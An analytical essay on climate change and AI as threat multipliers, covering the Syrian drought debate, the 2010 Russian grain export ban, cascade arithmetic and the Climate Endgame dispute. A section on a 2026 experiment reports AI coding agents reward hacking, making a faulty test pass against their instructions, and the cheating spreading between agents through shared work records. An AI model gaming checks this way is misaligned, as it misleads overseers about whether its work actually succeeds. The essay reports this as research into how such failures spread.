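Three replies appeared in the same journal in 2017. *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023) summarises them and the rest of the academic dispute. Kelley's team answered that natural variation alone could not explain the drying. They accepted that population growth, bad farming policy and economic reform had strained Syria's water supply, but maintained that the drought had set off the collapse. Peter Gleick, a water researcher whose own work Selby had criticised, objected that rainfall alone is a poor measure of drought, which also depends on temperature, soil moisture and groundwater.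 He added that Selby's team had attacked the claim that climate change "caused" the war, when most researchers had said only that it contributed.

Selby and his co-authors had anticipated this point. They listed four claims that people made about Syria: that climate was the final spark, the main cause, a significant contributor, or a contributor of unknown importance. Kelley's paper alone moved between several of these. Anyone who refutes the stronger claims can still be told that the weakest one stands, but their rejoinder called that one "impossible to falsify, and hence close to meaningless". In a passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Climate change and the war in the Syria*, they also wrote that it would be incredible if climate change were to have no significant effect on conflict.

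Later research has mostly weakened the drought explanation but has not ruled it out. *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus* (Eklund, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) found no support for an agricultural collapse, since satellite images show that croplands recovered quickly after 2009. But a 2020 study by Konstantin Ash and Nick Obradovich, which Angermayr and colleagues also summarise, offers some support for the role of migration. It used night-time brightness to estimate where people had moved. Areas under drought grew dimmer, which suggests that people left, but these areas were no more likely to see protests. Sunni Arab areas that had grown brighter were more likely to see them. However, brightness cannot be used to tell displaced farmers from Iraqi refugees, and across all areas its link with protest disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

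The first step of the argument, that climate change contributed to the drought, has held up best under criticism. The political scientist Cullen Hendrix found the evidence for this convincing, but thought that Kelley's team had done very little to show that the drought caused the war.

### What one war can show

Hendrix (2017) points out in *A comment on “Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited”* that the drought also hit Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus, none of which had widespread violence. Such a drought is therefore not enough to start a war, but it could still be a threat multiplier, because multiplying a small risk still gives a small risk. For example, a factor that doubles the risk of civil war would raise it from 10 to 20 per cent in a fragile country, but only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in a stable one.

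A multiplier of this kind is almost impossible to detect in any single case. Suppose a drought doubles a country's yearly risk of civil war from 2 to 4 per cent. Then 96 out of 100 drought years will still pass without a new war, and half of the wars that do break out would have happened anyway. A researcher would need about 1,100 drought years and as many ordinary years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Syria and its three neighbours provide only a handful. As Hendrix points out, the best evidence on climate and conflict comes from statistical studies of hundreds or thousands of cases. Those studies support claims about probabilities but can't establish why a particular war began.

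Because even the large studies disagree, *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) instead drew on the judgments of 11 leading researchers, including Hendrix, some of whom had published opposite conclusions. In interviews of six to eight hours, each researcher estimated probabilities and explained how they might be wrong. The group then debated the results for two days, and each member could revise their estimates afterwards.

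All 11 experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. On average, they thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of conflicts so far. Assuming that societies stay as they are today, they put the probability of a substantial increase in risk at 13 per cent in a world 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation and 26 per cent in one 4 °C warmer. They were less sure about the effects of greater warming, and their individual estimates for 4 °C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

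The experts picked out poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as the most important of 16 causes of conflict. They judged all four to be fairly insensitive to climate. Economic shocks and dependence on natural resources were more sensitive to climate but mattered less for conflict overall. These two factors could also reduce conflict, since people sometimes respond to scarcity by cooperating. A threat multiplier can therefore strongly affect a factor that contributes little to the final danger.

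These figures are judgements. Mach and colleagues counted natural variation, such as a dry year that would have occurred anyway, together with climate change. Hulme, one of Selby's co-authors, warns against confusing the two in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*. A similar confusion can arise in discussions of AI. People spread lies and lost faith in their governments long before chatbots existed, so using a measure of all online misinformation to estimate AI's effect would overstate it.

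### Existential risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord applies the same idea to existential catastrophe. He defines an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. Ord borrows the concept from public health, where researchers count deaths both by disease and by factors such as smoking, which kill through several diseases. To measure a factor's contribution, he compares the current total risk with what it would be if the factor were as low as possible.

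Ord's main example is war between great powers. Such a war might not end humanity, but it could lead countries to build worse weapons and stop cooperating on everything else. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. If he knew there would be no great-power war in that time, he would expect the risk to fall by roughly a tenth. The possibility of such a war therefore adds more than one percentage point to his total, which is more than he assigns to most individual dangers.

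A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, with probabilities of 2 and 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98 per cent.

Now add a factor that raises each danger by half, to 3 and 1.5 per cent:

1 − (0.97 × 0.985) ≈ 4.46 per cent.

The factor adds about 1.5 percentage points without causing any catastrophe itself. Removing it would do slightly more good than eliminating the smaller danger.

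If a second factor of the same strength appears, the total rises to about 6.65 per cent. Each factor accounts for either 1.5 or 2.2 points, depending on which is counted first. When causes multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct way to divide the total effect between them. This applies to part of the argument about Syria. If drought did more damage because fuel had become so expensive, there is no single correct figure for the percentage of the migration that was due to drought.

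Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen applied Ord's concept to AI in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT came out. They considered systems that already existed or seemed likely within a decade, without assuming that any would be superintelligent. They hypothesized that these systems make known dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, more likely. The systems might do this by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and by affecting the quality of the information people rely on. For example, military competition over AI could worsen relations between nuclear powers, and recommendation algorithms that spread falsehoods could make it harder for a country to agree on how to fight a pandemic.

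The paper makes a good case that such pathways exist. It does not estimate how much AI adds to any of the dangers, so it gives no figure to replace the "half" in the calculation above. If AI raised each danger by a hundredth, it would add only about 0.03 percentage points. The same systems might also lower some of the dangers, for instance by speeding up vaccine design, and the calculation has to include that.

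### Persuasion as a test

One of the proposed pathways can be tested by experiment. If AI can change what many people believe, whoever controls it could turn them against one another or their institutions, and a divided society might respond badly to the next crisis.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. As the donations show, persuasion can serve good causes as well as bad ones.

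The accumulative hypothesis, however, is more concerned with influence that builds up unnoticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

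This result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which small nudges add up. Either the nudges had very little effect, or the effect faded almost as fast as it built up. The experiment covered one policy for two months, and a one-point shift could still decide a close referendum if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way. But rival chatbots might push in different directions, and a company that tried this would take a large legal and commercial risk for a small effect.

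The 21-point change is more worrying, although people who know a chatbot is arguing with them can walk away. How much the result matters for a society's long-term resilience depends on how long the change lasts and how many people would choose to have such a conversation outside an experiment.

Neither study examines the effects of a change in opinion. Many steps separate changing someone's mind about an economic policy from making a country unable to handle a pandemic. As with Kelley's evidence on Syria, the first step has been measured carefully, but there is very little evidence on the last. The ranking by Mach's experts suggests why this gap matters. AI may have a large effect on opinions while opinions have only a small effect on whether a crisis becomes a catastrophe.

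### A comparison group for AI

For now, no observation could count against the claim that AI is a threat multiplier, just as none could count against the claim that climate change contributed to Syria's war by some unspecified amount. To make the AI claim testable, its proponents would have to name a particular danger, specify how much AI increases it, and identify places or people with less exposure to AI for comparison.

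Nobody can run that test on existential catastrophe, because it has never happened and would leave no one to compare. Researchers would have to study smaller crises, such as bank runs or disputed elections, and hope that what weakens a society in those also weakens it in a worse crisis.

Researchers would need four groups to tell whether AI multiplies the danger from a crisis or only adds to it. These are regions with heavy and with light use of AI, each with and without a crisis. Suppose that serious violence breaks out in 1 per cent of light-use regions after an ordinary election and in 4 per cent after a disputed one. In heavy-use regions, it breaks out in 1.5 per cent after an ordinary election. If AI multiplies the danger, a disputed election in those regions should lead to violence in about 6 per cent of cases. If AI only adds 0.5 percentage points, the figure should be about 4.5 per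 cent. Researchers could not tell these effects apart without the groups that had no crisis.

By the same calculation as for droughts, a study would need around 1,900 disputed elections in each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 4 per cent from one of 6 per cent, far more than any researcher will find. Researchers could more practically study common outcomes, such as how many people follow an evacuation order or how quickly withdrawals stop after a false rumour about a bank. These outcomes are also closer to measuring how well a society responds, which is what the accumulative hypothesis is about.

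Heavy users of AI also tend to live in richer countries with stronger institutions than light users do, which could hide a harmful effect. Random or accidental differences in access would help isolate AI's effect. Companies often release a feature in some countries months before others, and Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023. But a fabricated video made in one country can circulate in another where hardly anyone uses AI, so even regions with little AI use are partly exposed. A drought is confined to one area, and there will always be places with rain to compare it with. Regions with little AI use are becoming fewer, and data on how they cope with crises will be hard to collect later.

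## Cascading impacts and the 2010 Russian heatwave

A drought in one area can have effects far beyond it. Climate researchers call this a risk cascade, a chain in which one harmful impact sets off others, often in other sectors or countries. The accumulative hypothesis depends on cascades, because local disruptions have to spread before they can bring down a whole society. The best-known climate example began in Russia in summer 2010 and, by some accounts, helped cause a revolution in Egypt.

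### From the heat to the export ban

In July 2010, western Russia had its highest temperatures in 130 years. By mid-August, the heat and drought had killed an estimated 15,000 people and cost an estimated $15 billion, according to climate scientist Ricky Rood's blog.

Researchers at first seemed to disagree about whether greenhouse gases were responsible for the heatwave. One team blamed a natural weather pattern that kept cooler air away, while another calculated an 80 per cent chance that the July record would not have happened without global warming. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that both teams could be right. Natural variation explained most of the heatwave's intensity, but warming had made one that severe about three times more likely.

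The loss of grain is the best-documented link in the causal chain. The Climate Diplomacy case study *Droughts and the Grain Export Ban in Russia* reports that the country's grain output fell from 97 million tonnes in 2009 to about 60 million in 2010. Estimates made during the summer of the fall in wheat output alone ranged from 20 per cent to more than 30 per cent.

On 5 August Prime Minister Vladimir Putin announced a ban on grain exports, starting ten days later. He said the ban was meant to hold down food prices at home, save the country's cattle and build up reserves (quoted in PBS's *Russia Wheat Export Ban Pushes Prices Near 2-Year High*, 2010). Some exporters also stood to gain. The Food Security Portal cites a newspaper report that traders at Glencore, the world's largest commodity trader, had asked for a ban so that companies could renegotiate their contracts. The government first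 planned to lift the ban at the end of December, then extended it to the end of June 2011.

US Department of Agriculture forecasts suggest that Russia's export ban withheld at least 4 million tonnes of wheat that the drought had not destroyed. According to Baking Business' *Drought and ban interrupt Russia's march to dominance*, the department cut its forecast for the Russian wheat crop by 8 million tonnes between July and August. After the ban, it cut its forecast for Russian wheat exports from 15 million tonnes to 3 million. Even if every lost tonne had come out of exports, Russia would still have had 7 million tonnes to sell abroad, 4 million more than the forecast made after the ban.

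### From the ban to bread and protest

The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American foreign-policy think tank, estimated that drought in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had reduced the world's wheat supply by less than 2 per cent, yet prices had risen by 50 per cent since June. Part of the reason is that people eat almost as much bread when it gets more expensive. If buyers cut their purchases by 1 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in price, a 2 per cent shortage raises the price by 20 per cent. Fear of further shortages can push it higher.

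The ban explains only some of the increase. Prices began rising in the second week of June, almost two months before Putin's announcement, and Rice Today's *Global wheat markets in turmoil* reports that heavy rain had also damaged the Canadian crop. None of these accounts isolates the ban's share, but the food crisis of 2006 to 2008 gives a rough idea of how much such policies can raise prices. Export bans and measures to make imports cheaper accounted for about one-ninth of the 83 per cent rise in the world maize price in that period, and for a larger share, though not most, of the rises in wheat and rice prices.

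In *The Impact of Russia's 2010 Grain Export Ban*, a report for Oxfam, Welton (2011) calls export bans a poor way to manage prices, even at home. A ban can still look sensible to the country that imposes it, because it keeps grain at home while foreigners pay the higher price. Bans also affect the next crisis, because importers who expect exporters to stop selling will buy extra at the first sign of trouble, which drives up prices before there is any shortage.

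Egypt bought about half its imported wheat from Russia. Its state buyer had been paying $183 a tonne, and after the ban it paid around $280 for French and American wheat. A former trade minister put the extra cost for 2010 at almost $700 million. Climate Diplomacy holds the ban partly responsible for unrest in Egypt, where protests forced out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011.

This last link is much weaker than the others. The Egyptian state sold subsidised bread at a fixed price, so the treasury absorbed much of the increase before it reached poor households. The protesters called for bread, but they also wanted an end to police brutality and Mubarak's three-decade rule, and Tunisians had just shown that an uprising could succeed. In Pakistan, another large customer of Russia's, wheat prices rose by 16 per cent and poverty increased, but the government survived. As with the Syrian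 drought, expensive food may have made an uprising more likely, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Responses as a cause of risk

The export ban was a response to the heatwave, and it hurt people whom the heatwave never touched. Older descriptions of climate risk left out such responses, and climate scientists treated people's ability to respond as part of their vulnerability. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) proposed counting responses among the causes of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Treating responses separately draws attention to what decision-makers choose, including doing nothing or knowingly moving a risk onto someone else.

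The framework sorts assessments into three levels of complexity. A first-level assessment includes one driver for each component of a risk, such as extreme heat, how long a railway is exposed to it, how much heat the rails tolerate, and restrictions on ships that could carry the freight instead. The second level adds interactions between drivers, as when drought, heat and wind together contribute to a wildfire. The third level covers interactions between whole risks, including cascades.

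Cape Town's drought of 2015 to 2018 shows why the third level matters. As the city of four million nearly ran out of water, wealthy households paid for their own supplies. This made sense for them and eased demand, but it threatened the income the city needed for its water system. Planners had not considered this combination of effects. Similarly, when Caribbean fishers catch less in the open sea, they may turn to shallow water and damage the coral reefs there. Reefs absorb most of the energy of incoming waves, so this damage makes the next hurricane more harmful on land.

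In both cases, someone who assessed only the original hazard would have missed much of the danger. The framework helps people find such connections, but not estimate their strength. At the third level almost anything can affect almost anything else, and an assessor still has to decide which connections to leave out.

### When several harvests fail at once

World markets coped with one bad Russian harvest, though not without harm. Several simultaneous failures would be harder to manage. In the often-quoted *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*, Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018) calculated the chance that the four largest maize exporters (the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine) would all lose more than 10 per cent of their production in the same year. That chance is practically zero today, but rises to 7 per cent a year with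 2 °C of warming and 86 per cent with 4 °C.

Kemp and colleagues repeat these numbers in *Climate Endgame*, but say that the four regions account for 87 per cent of the world's maize production, whereas the original study gives this as their share of exports. For the four largest producers, with China in place of Ukraine, the chances are 6 and 87 per cent. The study also measures warming from the 1980s and 1990s, when the world was already about half a degree warmer than before industrialisation, and calculates losses only in each country's most productive area.

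Tigchelaar and colleagues measure losses against the harvests of 1999 to 2008, so their 86 per cent is not the chance of a sudden shock. At 4 °C, average production in the United States is 46 per cent lower than in that period, so a loss of more than 10 per cent happens practically every year. Farmers and traders would have decades to notice the decline. The calculation also assumes that nobody breeds more heat-tolerant maize and that farming methods stay the same. It uses temperatures well outside the range on which the team could test its models.

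Nor do the failures cause one another. The study assumes that the weather varies independently between the regions, so the joint probability is simply the four national probabilities multiplied together. At 2 °C this is

0.686 × 0.387 × 0.500 × 0.518 ≈ 0.069, or about 7 per cent.

The harvests fail together because the same warming affects all of them. A cascade would begin if the shortage then led governments to ban exports.

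*Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) estimates a 52 per cent chance that, if emissions follow a middle course, at least one drought before 2100 will break by a wide margin the record for the share of the world's maize land affected. Estimates from different climate models range from 32 to 80 per cent. Averaged over the period, 52 per cent is about 1 per cent a year. Several moderately bad regional droughts at the same time are enough to break the record this way, even if none of them is extraordinary. This is close to what the accumulative hypothesis predicts for AI.

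### A map from climate to collapse

In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) tried to map all the steps by which climate change could lead through hunger to the collapse of a society. They screened about 3,000 publications and kept 41 studies that used data from 1990 onwards. They drew a diagram of causes and effects for each study, then merged the diagrams into one with 39 variables, 105 links and about 32,000 feedback loops, which are paths that lead from a variable back to itself.

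Thicker lines on the map mark the links that more studies have examined. Twenty of the studies deal with deaths in conflict, twelve with emigration and nine with starvation. Researchers know fairly well how little food a person can survive on, but they have no comparable threshold for when hunger leads to conflict or emigration. None of the studies connects starvation, conflict or emigration to collapse. Richards and colleagues expected this gap, because no present-day society has collapsed by their definition.

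There are so many loops mostly because 105 links can be combined in many ways. A loop can be so weak that its effect disappears after one turn, and some loops reduce the original disturbance. The map is useful as a list of routes to investigate, but researchers also need to know how strong the links are to judge how far a disturbance would travel.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose that each failure causes r further failures on average. One initial failure causes r others, these cause r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the expected total is

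1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

| r | Expected total number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only about 0.2 failures to the total, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. If r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail. A society could therefore lose resilience for years with little visible effect before a further small loss doubles the damage from each shock.

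Cascades also vary widely in size. If the number of further failures that each failure causes varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), more than half of all cascades at r = 0.95 stop after one or two failures, and a few very large ones raise the average to 20. Even at r = 1.2, about two-thirds of initial failures lead to cascades that die out on their own. A long record of incidents that stayed small is therefore only weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

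The formula suits cascades in which each failure is of the same kind, such as one bank bringing down another. In Russia, heat ruined the harvest, the lost harvest led to an export ban, and the ban helped raise prices, so no single r describes every step. The value of r also changes during a real cascade. Governments raise it by banning exports and lower it by releasing stored grain.

### What AI governance borrows from climate policy

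Complexity theory is the study of systems whose many parts interact so closely that nobody can predict the whole from the parts. Kolt and colleagues apply it to AI and borrow several ideas from climate and environmental governance. One is adaptive management, in which regulators treat rules as provisional and revise them after observing their effects. Another is the precautionary principle, which supports acting before the evidence is complete. Kolt and colleagues defend precaution against the objection that it gives up a technology's benefits because of unproven dangers. They argue that when harm spreads from system to system, the damage from delay multiplies, while the losses from acting early often only add up.

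This reply depends on r, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If r is 2 and each round of failures takes a week, waiting four weeks makes the weekly number of new failures 16 times larger. If r is 0.5, the total damage will only reach about twice the initial damage, so a regulator can wait for better evidence. Kolt and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at how closely an AI system is connected to others, but they do not estimate r for any real system.

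One of their main concerns is the foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many companies build products on. A flaw in the model can appear in all of those products. This resembles the maize harvests more than a cascade, because the products fail for a shared reason and not because of one another. Shared failures and cascades often occur together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and this shared failure cascaded to airlines, which cancelled thousands of flights. Using a variety of models would help against shared failures, while backup systems and barriers between networks would help against cascades.

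Regulation can also move harm elsewhere, as the export ban did. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies redesign their products around a regulator's categories, so that harm moves to places nobody is monitoring. The argument is general, and how often this happens is an empirical question. But it gives regulators a reason to check where a risk has gone when it disappears from their figures.

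### Cheating among AI agents

Experiments can now measure how one kind of failure spreads between AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code tailored to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its program produce that wrong answer.

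Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. When they worked alone, agents running the most-used model cheated in 7 per cent of cases. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the record cheated.

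The experiment closest to a cascade used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always worked honestly. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

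Contagion explains only part of this. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the agents that were free to choose, so most of the first 11 per cent cannot have copied it. In a follow-up experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated with no cheat to imitate, after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Beyond the planted cheater, chance and the agents' own choices determined which agents had a cheating neighbour. Experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw provide better evidence for contagion. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in one model and from 17 to 58 per cent in another.

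The spread also had limits. On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, most of the predecessor's bad influence disappeared.

A cascade across society would need several things that these experiments leave out. The cheating spread between copies of one model doing the same task, whereas the Russian shock had to pass from farms to ministries to markets. A program that passes a faulty test harms nobody until someone relies on it. Nobody in the experiments noticed the cheating and stopped it, as a company would probably try to do once its software began to fail. If a cascade has to pass through five steps, each with an even chance of stopping it, only about 3 per cent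 of cascades get through.

Some of these barriers may weaken, since companies already let large teams of agents build on shared code. Researchers could roughly estimate r outside the laboratory by recording how many other organisations each serious AI failure disrupted and whether those organisations disrupted others in turn.

### Links that absorb shocks

The connections that spread a shock can also absorb it. If one of ten equal regions loses a fifth of its harvest, its people may go hungry if it has to manage alone, but if all ten share the loss, each has only 2 per cent less to eat. In the European heatwave of 2018, some crop yields in central and northern Europe fell by up to half, but southern Europe had more rain than usual and good harvests. According to Simpson and colleagues, those harvests prevented sharp price rises. Even in 2010, Egypt could replace Russian wheat with French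 and American wheat, at a higher price.

Sharing food through trade works as long as most regions have some to spare. *Synchronized failure of global crop production* (2019) estimates that if every region had its worst harvest at once, the world would lose between 17 and 34 per cent of its rice, wheat, soybeans and maize. Trade could then only change who went without. Sharing also requires trade to stay open. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*, a review of research on Africa, warns that export restrictions and low stocks undermine the system just when people need it.

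Networks are more fragile when everyone depends on the same few suppliers. Maize importers rely on four countries, for example, and many AI products rely on a handful of models. But this concentration means that a company can fix a foundation model for all its users at once.

Vaid's agents could pass on warnings as well as cheats. When the honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating stood at 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30 per cent. In a smaller experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat if nobody objected, 12 if one agent posted a warning and 2 if two did. But 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20 per cent if it had not yet given a verdict.

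## Neglected worst cases and the Climate Endgame dispute

The potential harm from climate change depends on how far the world warms and how well societies cope, and researchers know least about the worst combinations of the two. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues call for research on whether warming could lead to worldwide collapse or even human extinction. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100, and argue that scientists have neglected it. Kasirzadeh makes nearly the opposite complaint about research on existential risk from AI, which began with the most extreme case.

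### Counting temperatures

Much of the evidence of neglect comes from *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), which counted every figure given in degrees Celsius in IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019. It compared the counts with an estimate of how likely each level of warming would be if CO2 reached 700 parts per million, as it did by 2100 in many scenarios of the time. Warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received just over 10 per cent of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a probability of 10 per cent and received less than 1 per cent of the mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C.

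The method is crude because many of the temperatures it counts have nothing to do with global warming. One long report mentioned 8 °C only three times, including once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the best temperature for salmon. Very high levels of global warming therefore probably received even less coverage than the count indicates.

The choice of 700 parts per million matters more. Jehn and colleagues also tried 550, the level they expected if governments carried out their announced policies. At 550, the mentions roughly matched the probabilities once the researchers left out a special report on 1.5 °C that governments had requested. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much CO2 people will emit, which later became the main point of dispute.

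Kemp and colleagues argue that worst cases are neglected partly because the Paris Agreement led researchers to concentrate on its limits of 1.5 and 2 °C. They add that climate scientists tend to avoid drama, and that complex risks are harder to assess than simple ones. By contrast, a 2026 analysis by Galiani and colleagues, quoted in The Spectator Australia, found that the IPCC's public summaries emphasise the more severe figures in the technical evidence. Both findings can be correct, since authors can stress the high end of a range that leaves out the extremes.

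A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 9 per cent discussed more extreme effects, or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports up to 2022 covered catastrophic climate change, and Kemp and colleagues propose that the next one should.

### What the research would involve

*Climate Endgame* sets out four strands of research. The first would cover long-term extreme states of the climate, including irreversible changes. The second would examine how warming could cause mass death and illness through famine, extreme weather, war and insect-borne disease. The third would examine what makes societies fragile and how their responses can spread the damage. The fourth would combine the results into what Kemp and colleagues call "integrated catastrophe assessments".

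Such an assessment would resemble the stress tests regulators run on banks. Researchers would agree on standard disasters and feed them into models of food supply, finance and health, some adapted from models of the 2008 financial crisis. The results could show where shortages would become critical, or which governments might ban food exports. Expert judgement would fill some of the gaps, and citizens' assemblies or similar bodies would then discuss what to do.

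The paper also introduces latent risk, which is dormant under some conditions and active under others. For example, a country might manage poor harvests and damaged ports in normal times, but these could prevent it from recovering after a nuclear war. This idea is very close to the accumulative hypothesis about AI.

### The critics' case

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but denied that researchers were neglecting them. They counted mentions of scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that about half of those in the IPCC's two most recent reports on impacts referred to RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, in which very high emissions warm the world by well over 4 °C by 2100.

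The two counts are compatible. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 examines a very hot world, but a search for "4 °C" could easily miss it. The study also may not cover what happens after the harvest fails. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reply to Burgess et al* that a scenario specifies emissions, while a catastrophe also depends on how the climate and societies react. Burgess and colleagues have a good case that researchers have not ignored high temperatures, but the worst social consequences remain poorly studied, as the gaps in Richards and colleagues' map showed.

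Burgess and colleagues also objected to *Climate Endgame*'s use of SSP3-7.0, a scenario with heavy coal use, no climate policy and fast population growth, which they considered implausible. Using this scenario, the paper warned that around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. Burgess and colleagues suggested SSP2-4.5 as a more realistic high end, with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. In economic models, that much warming does damage worth roughly 2 to 15 per cent of world GDP. Even in a pessimistic scenario for growth, income per person would more than double by 2100 in most countries.

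Their last concern was how people use predictions of disaster. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis. Kemp and colleagues answered with the example of nuclear winter, saying that research on that outcome strengthened the movement for disarmament. These examples show that frightening forecasts can lead to good or bad policy, but not whether a particular forecast is sound.

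The reply also contains a small calculation. Disaster could arise in any of five layers: emissions, the climate's response to them, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer has a 99 per cent chance of turning out without catastrophe, the chance that all five do is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95,

which leaves a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 99 per cent is only an assumption, and the calculation treats a bad result in any one layer as enough. Yet high emissions would do little harm if the climate barely responded to them. If a catastrophe required bad results in at least two layers, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent. Kemp and colleagues rightly note that the layers are not independent, and this would raise the second figure, because one bad result would make another more likely.

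### The retirement of RCP8.5

RCP8.5 assumes that coal use will roughly quintuple by 2100. When *Climate Endgame* came out, it was still the scenario that best matched total emissions up to that point, although Kemp and colleagues acknowledged that cheap renewable energy might change this. In April 2026, the group that designs scenarios for the world's climate models dropped RCP8.5's successor. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call emissions that high implausible, citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

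The new High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible". In the version chosen, nationalism and regional conflict lead governments to abandon climate policy. According to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), this scenario leads to 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, with about half the total CO2 emissions of its predecessor. The highest scenarios in the previous three rounds of IPCC reports had all reached 4.6 to 4.9 °C. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster) recounts that President Trump responded by posting that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But RCP8.5 was one possible future among several, and its retirement is not evidence against the physics that connects emissions to warming.

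Lower emissions reduce the chance of extreme warming but don't rule it out. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 in the High scenario if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Temperatures would keep rising after 2100, and Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* estimates that around 2150 they would reach the level once projected for 2100. In the Medium scenario, which continues today's policies, warming reaches 2.9 °C in 2100 and has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150.

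Roger Pielke, one of Burgess's co-authors, thinks that campaigners are using such figures to bring back the old extremes. In *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, 2026), a response to a newspaper article that Hausfather co-wrote, he objects partly that scenarios are not forecasts. Van Vuuren and colleagues would agree, since they assign no probabilities to their scenarios. The one-in-four chance applies only if emissions follow the Medium path for more than a century. The scenarios also leave out any damage that warming does to the economy, which matters most when warming is high.

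Burgess and colleagues were right about RCP8.5, but the high end of their own estimates now looks too low. The Medium scenario's 2.9 °C is near the middle of the range they gave for SSP2-4.5 and just below Kemp and colleagues' 3 °C threshold for extreme climate change. Modellers will now run every scenario to at least 2150 and some to 2500, which partly addresses another complaint in *Climate Endgame*, that studies usually stop at 2100.

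### Why unlikely outcomes can dominate

Even if extreme warming is unlikely, it might be bad enough to outweigh every other outcome. The economist Martin Weitzman argued this using probability distributions with fat tails, in which the chance of an outcome remains significant even far from the average. War deaths have a fat tail because a few wars are vastly deadlier than most. Nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, so people's heights have a thin tail.

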